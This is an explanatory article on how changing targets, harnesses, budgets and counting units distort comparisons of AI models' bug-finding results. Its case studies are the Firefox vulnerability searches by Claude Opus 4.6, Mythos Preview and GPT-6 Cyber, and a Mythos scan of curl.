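# How a changing target distorts comparisons between generations of AI models

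## Why results on a changing target mislead

AI companies and outside testers regularly compare a new model with its predecessor. They give both models the same kind of work, such as finding security flaws in a program, fixing bugs in a software project or solving open problems in mathematics, and count each model's successes. Readers then take the difference between the counts as the improvement from one generation to the next.

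The two counts often come from tests run months apart, and the target has changed in between. Programmers have fixed the flaws that the older model reported and written new code with new flaws. On a list of open problems, people have solved the easier ones. The difference in counts therefore combines the effect of those changes with the *gain*, the part due to the newer model itself (some authors call it *uplift*). This can hide a large gain or suggest one that never happened, and nobody can tell which from the two counts alone.

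### What goes into a result

A result depends on the model, the target, the harness and the budget. The *target* is what the testers point the model at, such as a codebase (a program's full source code), a device, a set of tasks or a list of open problems. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, repeated attempts and checks. The *budget* is the limit on the attempts, running time or money the model may use.

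*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no ability to act. The harness runs the loop in which the model reads the current state, chooses an action, sees the outcome and chooses again. Model and harness together make an *agent*, so testing an agent tests both, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out.

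Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares such gaps with the 2 to 4 points that papers report as meaningful advances between models. If a newer model is tested in a newer harness, the harness alone may account for a difference of nearly ten points.

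Time budgets cause a different problem, because doubling the time for both models can raise one score and leave the other unchanged. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it.

Chance also makes a single run of each generation weak evidence, even on a target that has not changed. In the same experiments, among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of an identical configuration. Searches for security flaws are no steadier. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs of each model over the same code, and a model's count of flaws could change by a third from one run to the other.

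### Vulnerabilities, patches and dates

Many of the clearest cases come from computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A *bug* is any fault in code. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system "that could be exploited or triggered by a threat source", according to one definition listed by NIST, the US standards institute. An *exploit* is a method or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a test may count either. A *patch* is a change to the code that corrects a security or functional problem; NIST's entry for *Update* covers both kinds.

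A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, but sources use the term differently, so their counts may not be comparable. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* applies the term to any vulnerability without a public patch or fix, while the Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only those that attackers exploited before a public patch was available. An *N-day* is a publicly disclosed vulnerability, with N standing for the number of days since it became public. Splunk's *Zero-Day Attacks* explains that N-days usually have patches but remain dangerous on systems whose owners have not installed them.

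The disclosure date also matters because of a language model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. If a vulnerability became public before the cutoff, a model that appears to find it may be recalling it. This is a form of *contamination*, which occurs when a test's answers are in a model's training data or accessible to it during the test. Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so contamination on an old set of bugs tends to favor the newer model.

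Cutoffs are also imprecise. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes a developer's reported cutoff from the effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, and finds that the two can differ drastically. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends that strict testers use the model's release date as an upper bound on the cutoff, which leaves little to test on. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), some current models have stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, so only a few months of tasks fall after even the stated cutoffs.

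A *snapshot* is one dated version of a target, recorded so that testers can return to it. It is *frozen* if every model is tested on it. Recording the source code alone may not be enough. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in Android apps, records the exact version of the app's code, the server software it connects to and the configuration in which both run. A change in any of these could add or remove the vulnerability that the model is looking for.

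### A simple model of finding bugs

Suppose that model *m*, in a single attempt, finds bug *i* with probability p(m,i). It misses the bug with probability 1 − p(m,i). If it makes k independent attempts, all of them miss with probability (1 − p(m,i))^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(m,i))^k. Adding this up over every bug present in the code gives the number of different bugs the model should find on average:

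expected finds = Σ [1 − (1 − p(m,i))^k], summed over the bugs *i* present

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) applies the formula to fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software enormous numbers of generated inputs. It treats each kind of program behaviour, including bugs, as a species that the fuzzer may not have found yet, an idea Böhme borrowed from ecology in *STADS* (2018). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that make repeated attempts at a problem. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and on each one the probability of success approached 1 at the exponential rate the formula predicts.

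A model may find a bug in one scan and miss it in an identical one, so detection is better treated as a probability. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested models on real vulnerabilities that AI had discovered earlier, ran every scan four times. Of the combinations of model, vulnerability and test condition that succeeded at least once, 62% succeeded in only some of the four identical passes. A list of what a model found in one scan is therefore only a sample of what it can find.

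The probability of finding a bug varies enormously from bug to bug. Schaeffer and colleagues found a long tail of problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds, and Böhme and Falk found the same unevenness in the number of machines needed to find bugs. Doubling the machines lets a fuzzer find the bugs it already knows in half the time, but finding each additional new bug within the same time takes exponentially more machines. A search therefore mostly finds the bugs that are easy for it first, leaving mostly hard ones.

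The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it gives the wrong number if the harness passes notes from one attempt to the next. Even then, a bug that is hard to find in one attempt will generally remain harder to find than the bugs around it.

### Depletion and new code, in numbers

Suppose an invented codebase has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and each model gets one attempt (k = 1), so the expected number of finds is the sum of the probabilities. The old model finds an easy bug with probability 80% and a hard one with probability 5%. Its expected total is 80 + 5 = 85 bugs, and the maintainers fix all of them. The new model arrives some months later and finds an easy bug with probability 95% and a hard one with probability 30%. It is better at finding both kinds, and six times as likely to find a hard bug.

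On the original code, the new model would have found 95 + 30 = 125 bugs, 1.47 times as many as the old model. But the code has changed and now has only 20 easy bugs and 95 hard ones, of which the new model finds 19 + 28.5 = 47.5 on average. Comparing 47.5 with the old model's 85 makes the new model look little more than half as good.

This is *depletion*, the loss of findable bugs or solvable problems because earlier models, tools or people dealt with them. It biases the comparison against the newer model, and the bias grows with the thoroughness of the earlier search. If the old model had made ten attempts, it would have found nearly every easy bug and about 40 of the hard ones, because 1 − 0.95^10 is roughly 0.40. That is about 140 bugs, more than the new model finds in one attempt on untouched code. Only about 60 hard bugs would remain, and the new model would find about 18 of them in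 one attempt.

*New code* has the opposite effect. Developers keep adding features after the earlier test, and these bring new bugs that nobody has had a chance to remove. If they add 60 easy bugs, the new model finds 57 of them, and its total rises to 104.5. The apparent gain is now 1.23 times, which at least shows an improvement but is still well below the true gain on the original code.

| Code that the new model searches | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | New model's finds | Ratio to the old model's 85 |
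|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 100 | 100 | 125 | 1.47 |
| After the fixes | 20 | 95 | 47.5 | 0.56 |
| After the fixes, with new code | 80 | 95 | 104.5 | 1.23 |

The measured ratio can exceed the true figure of 1.47. About 82 new easy bugs would make the two match by accident, and 150 would give 190 finds and an apparent gain of 2.24. Someone who knows only that developers fixed many bugs and added much code can't tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the gain.

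In the example, all easy bugs are equally easy to find, so the 20 that the old model missed are no harder than the 80 it found. In real code, bugs vary in difficulty within any such class, and those that survive a search tend to be harder to find. The new model would then find fewer than 19 of the 20.

### Do bugs really run out?

Security researchers have argued for two decades over whether software has a limited stock of vulnerabilities that patching uses up. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), followed the operating system OpenBSD through 7.5 years and fifteen versions. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since the start of the study, and the rate of reports of these old vulnerabilities fell significantly. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and again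 found the software becoming less vulnerable with age. They add that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. These findings match the combination in the table, where the stock of old vulnerabilities runs down while new code adds more.

There is also evidence against a shrinking stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Rescorla modelled the rate of discovery in two widely used web servers, Apache and IIS, as roughly constant, which *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes as consistent with a dense supply that does not deplete. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing that there is no reason to think the supply is limited in practice.

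Even if Spring is right, the comparison between generations misleads if the *easy* bugs are found and fixed first, however many hard ones remain. In the example, 115 of the 200 original bugs are still there when the new model arrives, and it still looks worse. There is fairly good evidence that easy bugs do go first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) compared test releases of two browsers with the stable releases that most people use. It concluded that bug hunters probably find the easy vulnerabilities during development, when developers can patch them before the stable release. This conclusion was based on how often a second person rediscovered the same vulnerability, how many people were looking and how long patches took.

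### Other drift

*Drift* is any change in the target, its surroundings or its grading between two tests. Depletion and new code shift results in predictable directions, but other forms of drift can shift them either way.

A bug can become harder or easier to find even if nobody touches it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes agents tested on neighbouring commits (saved versions of a project's code) that all contained the same vulnerability. Success rates fluctuated from commit to commit. In one case, the agent found the vulnerability in one version but found no vulnerabilities after a small edit. In the formula, bug *i* is still present but p(m,i) has changed. Matching old and new versions bug for bug therefore doesn't remove all drift.

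Grading standards can also change. The newer model's count rises if reviewers accept weaker evidence the second time and falls if they have become stricter. Testers usually reach commercial models over the internet, so results may also change because the provider has updated the service or let it slow down under load. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) advises running the two sides of a comparison in parallel, or as close together in time as possible, which works only while the older model is still available.

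### Three designs that separate gain from drift

Keeping everything fixed also has drawbacks. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that fixed security tests become outdated as maintainers patch the software and the answers spread into training data, while results from tests on live systems become less comparable over time. They compare a good security test to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy, and suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for long-run comparison alongside a fresh set.

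Three designs deal with the problem more directly:

- A **frozen snapshot** gives every model the same dated version of the target, which removes depletion and new code but leaves contamination.
- **Cross-application** runs the older model on the newer target and the newer model on the older one, and so supplies the count that the example lacks: what the old model would find in the changed code.
- **Reintroduced bugs** are real bugs that developers once fixed and that testers put back into a later version of the code by undoing the relevant part of each fix, a method that *The Impact of Magma* (2026) calls forward-porting.

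## Firefox: different models on different versions of the browser

Three AI models searched Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, for security bugs in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in February. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in an April release. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber, its model for security work, had found 81 vulnerabilities. If these counts measured only the models' ability, models would have become twelve times better in about two months and then 70% worse by November.

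The counts support neither conclusion, because each model searched a later version of the browser than the previous model did, and the harness, the budget and the unit of counting also changed.

| Search | Model | Run by | Release with the fixes | Reported count | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Mostly Firefox 148 | 22 vulnerabilities | 14 |
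| By April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | Firefox 150 | 271 bugs | 180 |
| Announced November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Probably several, around Firefox 159 | 81 vulnerabilities | 81 |

### The three searches

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that began with a fixed target. The team had Opus 4.6 look for old, already published vulnerabilities in older versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data. The team therefore moved to the current version and looked for bugs that nobody had reported. This addressed the contamination problem, but it meant using a target that changes every few weeks.

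Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. These contained the 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Most of the fixes came out in Firefox 148. A chart Anthropic published with the results shows that 22 is more than all sources together reported in any month of 2025.

Mozilla ran the second search itself. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* divides the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 into 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug also requires unusual and complex steps from the victim, and a low one does little harm. Three smaller releases fixed more bugs that Mythos Preview had found, so the model's total is higher than 271.

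OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the third model on November 5, 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than earlier reports suggested.

These 81 are harder to tie to a version. Firefox 159 came out nine days before the announcement, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports second-hand that Mozilla credited OpenAI in that release's advisory (the public list of vulnerabilities fixed in a release). But Firefox 158 had already fixed some of the bugs OpenAI reported. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated October 13, credits at least six high-severity bugs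 to a researcher at OpenAI. It names the researcher but no model, so it is unclear whether the six are among the 81.

### What changed between the searches

At least six things besides the model changed, and most of them would have changed the count even if the same model had run every search. In the table, "understates" means the change makes the newer model look worse than it is.

| Change | 271 against 22 | 81 against 271 |
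|---|---|---|
| Bugs already fixed | Understates the gain, by a third at most | Understates it, possibly by a wide margin |
| New code | Overstates it, probably slightly | Overstates it, size unknown |
| Harness | Overstates it | Direction unknown |
| Parts of the browser searched | Probably overstates it | Direction unknown |
| Money spent | Probably overstates it | Direction unknown |
| Unit counted | Overstates it | Understates it |

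In the first comparison, depletion is the only change that clearly puts the newer model at a disadvantage, and Mozilla's monthly totals of security fixes give a rough upper limit on its effect. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 fixes a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, so it removed no more than about 140 bugs between the two searches. Even if Mythos Preview would have found all of them, its count would have been about 411 instead of 271.

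New code has the opposite effect, but two months of it probably explains little of the difference. Mozilla describes the finds as latent bugs, meaning they were already in the code. The twelve reports it made public as examples include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Both were in the code in February, so Opus 4.6 could have found them then if it had looked in the right files for long enough.

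GPT-6 Cyber was tested on a version of Firefox that other models had already searched far more thoroughly than the versions used to test earlier models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April alone. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix more in the autumn.

Suppose the 180 high-severity bugs from Firefox 150 had still been in the code when GPT-6 Cyber was tested. If it had found none of them, its count would have stayed at 81, or 0.45 times Mythos Preview's. If it had found all of them, its count would have been 261, or 1.45 times Mythos Preview's. It would have matched Mythos Preview by finding 99 of the 180, or 55%. That doesn't seem hard for bugs that another model had already found, but this is only a guess. The published counts don't show how many of the 180 it would have found,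 so we can't use them to determine even which model would have had the higher count.

Counting only "previously unknown" bugs depletes the pool somewhat further. A bug that Mozilla has found but not yet fixed is still in the code, but a model that finds it again gets no credit. The 81 therefore exclude the 30 known issues that GPT-6 Cyber showed to be more severe. The rule presumably reduced Opus 4.6's count much less in February, before Mozilla was using AI models to add bugs to its own queue.

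Redesigns can also leave fewer bugs to find. Several outside researchers had escaped Firefox's *sandbox*, the walled-off process that limits what a malicious web page can reach, by tampering with certain internal objects. Mozilla responded by freezing those objects, which blocked all attacks of this kind. Its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches and saw that many attempts at the same attack had failed. A redesign like this between two tests would lower the newer model's bug count without appearing in any tally of fixed bugs.

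About six months of development separate Firefox 150 from Firefox 159, so new code matters more in the second comparison. Version numbers are a poor guide to the amount of new code, because each version now represents less work than it did in the spring. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) describes a new two-week release cycle, and Mozilla's list of advisories confirms that Firefox 158, 159, 160 and 161 came out exactly two weeks apart.

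### The pipeline that Mozilla built after February

Mozilla had previously tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its code. Those models only read the code and flagged possible bugs, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The newer harnesses let a model write and run a test case to check whether a suspected bug occurs.

After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported, Mozilla built such a harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems. Engineers started with small experiments in which they told Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, watched it work and adjusted the instructions. Once that went well, they ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. They then connected the search to the rest of Mozilla's work on security bugs, which included choosing where to look, discarding duplicates, judging severity and shipping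 fixes. Mozilla calls the whole system a pipeline and says it took a lot of iteration with the engineers who received the bugs.

All this was ready when Mythos Preview arrived, so the new model benefited from weeks of tuning that Mozilla had done with the older one. The February search had run in Anthropic's own harness, which also gave the model tools for checking its findings, but its builders did not know Firefox as well as Mozilla's engineers do. Mozilla gives better models and better harnessing as the two main reasons why AI bug reports had improved so much within a few months, and doesn't try to estimate how much each contributed.

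Mozilla reports that in early experiments with the new harness, Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It could therefore find considerably more than the 22 it found in one two-week project. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview must be smaller than the counts of 22 and 271 suggest, unless depletion makes up the difference.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Cyber itself. Its harness may have been better or worse than Mozilla's, so the second comparison could be biased in either direction.

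### Where the models looked and what they spent

Anthropic's team began with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. The engine is exposed to attack and easy to analyze on its own. The team later moved to other areas. Mozilla started with sandbox escapes and then directed the models to particular files and functions, which it chose using both human judgment and automated signals.

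This matters because earlier tools had not searched all parts of the browser equally well. Mozilla says sandbox escapes are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, so years of fuzzing had presumably left more of the easy ones undiscovered. A model that looks for them will find more bugs than the same model would in code that fuzzers have already searched thoroughly.

Mozilla's rules for sandbox escapes were also generous. The search assumed that an attacker already controlled the walled-off process, and the model could rewrite the part of Firefox running inside it. The count therefore includes bugs that an attacker could use only together with another bug. Starting from that assumption is still a sensible way to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, which is a second line of defense, and Mozilla's bug bounty program has similar rules.

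OpenAI's search may have concentrated on different code. Of the six bugs that Mozilla's Firefox 158 advisory credits to OpenAI's researcher, five are in the JavaScript engine and closely related components, where Anthropic had started in February. Six bugs are too few to say much about the other 81, and the six may not even belong to the same group.

Spending is harder to determine because neither Anthropic's account nor Mozilla's gives the cost of finding the bugs. It probably rose, since the February project was a two-week scan by an outside team, while Mozilla ran many machines in parallel. More money buys more attempts, and in the invented codebase more attempts raised the count even with the same model.

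### Bugs, reports and CVEs

The three announcements count different things. Anthropic's 22 are *CVEs*, entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog. The 271 are individual bugs, 11 of them low-severity. The 81 are only the high-severity vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Cyber may have found others.

Until October, the number of CVEs also depended on who reported a bug. Mozilla normally gave each bug reported from outside its own CVE, but grouped bugs found by its own staff under a few "rollup" entries. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 includes the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview and 45 that Mozilla found by other means. Comparing CVEs would therefore have given 22 for Opus 4.6 and 3 for Mythos Preview, making the newer model look seven times worse.

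Mozilla announced in the Firefox 158 advisory that it would give each internal memory-safety bug its own CVE instead of grouping them under one. *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) gives the total for that release, and *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) counts 167 for Firefox 159. These figures are therefore not comparable with the CVE totals from the spring. In the Firefox security team's newsletter, Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since vendors don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they discover themselves.

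Anthropic's 112 reports are another way to count the results of the February search. Some had nothing to do with security, so 112 is too high as a count of security bugs. But 22 may be too low to compare with 271, which includes minor bugs. Dividing 271 by 112 gives an apparent improvement of 2.4 times, and dividing it by 22 gives 12.3 times, so the result can fall anywhere in that range depending only on what is counted.

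High-severity bugs are the best common unit available, because Mozilla rated the bugs in all three cases. The counts are 14, 180 and 81. Mozilla rates bugs fairly mechanically, based on the symptoms of the crash. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit certain kinds of memory error, and doesn't build an exploit to check. Anthropic has tested exploit writing separately, on known bugs in Firefox 147.

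The first ratio barely changes, from 12.3 to 12.9, because high-severity bugs made up about two-thirds of the finds in both searches. The second rises from 0.30 to 0.45. High-severity bugs also made up about two-thirds of the total in Firefox 159, for which Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 high-severity vulnerabilities out of 167. If GPT-6 Cyber's finds followed the same pattern, its 81 would correspond to about 125 bugs of all severities. So a good part of the apparent drop from 271 to 81 comes from counting bugs of all severities in April and only high-severity bugs in November. The rest of the drop combines the effect of the model with the effects of everything else that changed.

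### Where April's 423 fixes came from

Mozilla's breakdown of its April fixes is useful here because it shows several methods at work on the same browser at nearly the same time. Of the 423 bugs, 271 were the Mythos Preview finds in Firefox 150, and 41 came from outside reports. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, and Mozilla splits them roughly into thirds, or about 37 each:

- bugs that Mythos Preview found in the pipeline and Mozilla fixed in other releases;
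- bugs that other models found in the same pipeline;
- bugs that Mozilla found with other techniques, such as fuzzing.

Altogether, Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 bugs and the other models for about 37, a ratio of a little over 8. The models used the same pipeline on nearly the same code, so this comparison is more direct than one between the separate announcements, but the figures don't show whether Mozilla gave the models equal machine time. If it switched most of its scanning to Mythos Preview once that model was available, Mythos Preview would lead even if it were no better. The order of the searches also matters because the pipeline discards duplicates, so a bug that more than one model can find is credited only to the first to find it.

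The other fixes in April, about 78, came from outside reports and techniques such as fuzzing, not from Mozilla's AI pipeline. That is roughly three times the monthly total from all sources in 2025. Some outside reporters may have used AI models, and Mozilla may have cleared a backlog, but people also seem to have been putting more effort into finding Firefox bugs by every route.

### A better model or a bigger budget?

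Mozilla is convinced that the model did improve, and it has better evidence for this than the jump from 22 to 271. Once the pipeline existed, its engineers could swap in a new model with almost no extra work. They report that these upgrades improved every stage at once: finding potential bugs, writing test cases to demonstrate them, and explaining their cause and impact. Here the harness stays the same while the model changes, and the same people see the results before and after. Mozilla gives no counts for the swap, so this is evidence that the models improved, but not of how much.

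Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers spending as another factor. By its figures, 21 well-known organizations had 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered partners, including Mozilla, up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if someone had paid for as much searching.

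Epoch AI supports this with two signs that earlier models were already good at the task. According to AISLE, a security startup, some small open models also spot flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding. And in curl, a program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability. The AISLE result is the weaker evidence, because recognizing a flaw in code that someone else has singled out is much easier than finding it among thousands of files.

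The group concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is unclear. It thinks the benefit lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which bugs are serious. That would still matter a great deal to Mozilla, whose engineers must handle every report. It would also help explain why they noticed an improvement, whether or not the model found many more bugs per dollar.

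A larger budget alone could have taken Opus 4.6 well beyond 22 bugs in February. If language models behave like the fuzzers that Böhme and Falk studied, each additional bug eventually costs exponentially more, and finding twelve times as many would take far more than twelve times the money. But Opus 4.6 was probably not close to that point, since it found more bugs once Mozilla gave it a better harness. Mozilla's experience with swapping models makes it likely that Mythos Preview is also better at finding bugs. It is much less likely to be twelve times better, because the harness, the area searched, the unit and probably the budget all favored it.

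### The run that would settle it

Mozilla could answer the question for the two Anthropic models fairly cheaply by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in its present pipeline on the same files, taken from a snapshot of Firefox that predates the February fixes. Both models would get the same instructions and budget. Mozilla's staff would then rate the findings without knowing which model had produced them, and count every distinct bug, including those that both models found. Repeating the runs several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance. Running the test with more than one budget would also help answer Epoch AI's question of whether Opus 4.6 catches up when more money is spent on it.

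Contamination should be a small problem for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, at least for the bugs in Firefox 150, because both models existed before Mozilla shipped the fixes. It would be more serious for GPT-6 Cyber, which appeared more than six months later and may have been trained on many of the fixes. The safer way to compare GPT-6 Cyber with the two older models is to run them on the autumn version it searched, with all the new bugs it found still unfixed.

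Neither Anthropic's account of the February search nor Mozilla's of the April one includes such a run. OpenAI has published something closer to it for a different target, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run of OpenAI's pipeline that validated 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability would let someone with ordinary access to a machine take control of it. Using the model cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, a figure that the Firefox searches lack.

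An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 vulnerabilities in the same testing system, according to Free Press Journal, compared with 948 for GPT-6 Cyber. The harness therefore doesn't explain this 5.7-fold difference, but the difference measures the model's own improvement only if both models searched the same version of the kernel with the same budget. Even then, it would combine skill at finding vulnerabilities with skill at exploiting them, and Epoch AI saw clearer progress in exploiting them between earlier generations.

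## curl: scanning code that earlier tools had cleaned

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars, televisions and servers run its library, libcurl. In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview used the model to scan curl's source code, and the scan turned up one minor vulnerability. A few weeks earlier, the same model had found 271 security bugs in Firefox. Firefox is a far larger program, but some people took the curl result as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

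The curl maintainers had spent most of the previous year fixing bugs that other AI tools had found, so having fewer bugs left to find could explain much of the low count. They also publish which version introduced each vulnerability, so anyone can check what the scan missed.

### The May scan

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, signed up for access to Mythos but never received it. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that someone he doesn't name ran the scan for him and sent him the report.

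The model analyzed 178,000 lines of code and listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". curl's security team examined them for several hours and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false alarms.

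Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He thought it might be a little better, but not enough to make much difference. The earlier tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

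The same post contains a good reason to distrust this comparison. Stenberg says the first tools "had many more and easier bugs to find", and that new bugs are slowly getting harder to find as the team fixes the old ones. He uses this to explain why Mythos led to fewer fixes than earlier tools, but doesn't take it into account when he judges the model.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* collected industry reactions. Some people credited curl's heavily audited code. Others thought a model as good as Anthropic described should have found more, and Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organizations with access to Mythos had reported similar results. Ankur Sethi's reply, also titled *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, questioned the test because nobody outside knew how the unnamed person had run the scan or how well that person knew curl. Sethi bet that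 Stenberg would have got radically different results by running it himself.

### Three explanations and how to test them

A weak model, a strong model scanning code that earlier tools had already cleaned, and a shallow scan would all produce a low count. To help tell these apart, one could run an older model on the commit that Mythos scanned, and run Mythos on curl as it stood before the AI scans began.

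| Explanation | Older model on the May commit | Mythos on curl before the AI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is no better than older models | About as many bugs as Mythos found | Many bugs, but no more than an older model finds there |
| Mythos is better, but the easy bugs were gone | Fewer than Mythos found, perhaps none | Many bugs, and more than an older model finds there |
| The scan was shallow | More than Mythos found, if the search is thorough | Few in another shallow scan, many in a thorough one |

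Mythos would probably find plenty of bugs in the old version even if it were no better than its predecessors, because the easy ones would still be there. Its count would mean little without an older model's count on the same code. On the May commit, the numbers are so small that both models would need many scans. A model that finds one vulnerability in one scan could easily find none or three in the next.

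Rerunning the scan on an old version of curl risks contamination, because curl's fixes are public and Mythos may have seen them in training. The May scan also used curl's own file of past vulnerabilities to look for similar ones. For a rerun, that file would have to end at the date of the old code, or it would list some of the vulnerabilities Mythos was supposed to find.

To test whether the scan was shallow, someone could run Mythos on the May commit again with more time and better tools. Stenberg's post includes no such run, but it quotes the report's note on method. According to the note, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected bug against the source code. The note describes only reading and mentions no automated code analysis tools. In Mozilla's pipeline, by contrast, the model could write and run a test case for each suspected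 bug.

### Why a much better model may find only a few more bugs

Böhme and Falk's finding that each additional bug takes a fuzzer exponentially more work to find helps explain how a strong model could have found so little. Suppose an older model finds the easiest bug in half of its attempts, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth and so on. On average, it would find about 10 bugs in 1,000 attempts, 11 in 2,000 and 12 in 4,000, so each extra bug takes as many attempts as the entire search up to that point.

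Now suppose the maintainers fix every bug the older model found in its first 1,000 attempts. Another 1,000 attempts with the same model would find about one more bug, while a newer model that is ten times as likely to find each remaining bug would find three or four. On the original code, the newer model would have found about 14 bugs and the older model 10. The tenfold improvement adds only three or four bugs in either case, but anyone who compared the newer model's three or four bugs on the fixed code with the older model's 10 on the original code would think the newer model was worse.

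The calculation assumes that the same bugs are easy or hard for both models. This is roughly true of one fuzzer running on more machines, but it may be wrong for two language models, or for one model in two harnesses. A tool that is good at something its predecessors were bad at could find many bugs in code they had searched for months.

### What later scans found

People went on scanning curl after May, and they found a lot more.

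| Date in 2026 | Scan or release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Mythos scan | 1 low-severity vulnerability, about 20 other bugs |
| June 24 | curl 8.21.0 | 18 vulnerabilities, including the one from Mythos |
| September 2 | curl 8.22.0 | 9 vulnerabilities |
| October 14 | curl 8.23.0 | 24 vulnerabilities, 1 high and 23 low |
| November 5 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities: 5 confirmed as low, 36 ordinary bugs |

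The three releases account for 51 vulnerabilities. Up to May, curl had published 188 in almost thirty years.

Few of the vulnerabilities reported after Mythos's scan were in new code. According to curl's *CVEs*, at least twelve of the June vulnerabilities and all nine from September date from version 8.18.0 or earlier and were still present in 8.20.0, the last release before the scan. AISLE (2026) reports that one of its six June finds had been in the code since March 2001. October's high-severity flaw dates from February 2025. Even if one of the twelve is Mythos's own find, the scan almost certainly missed at least 21 vulnerabilities that were in the code in May, which means it found less than 5% of those now known.

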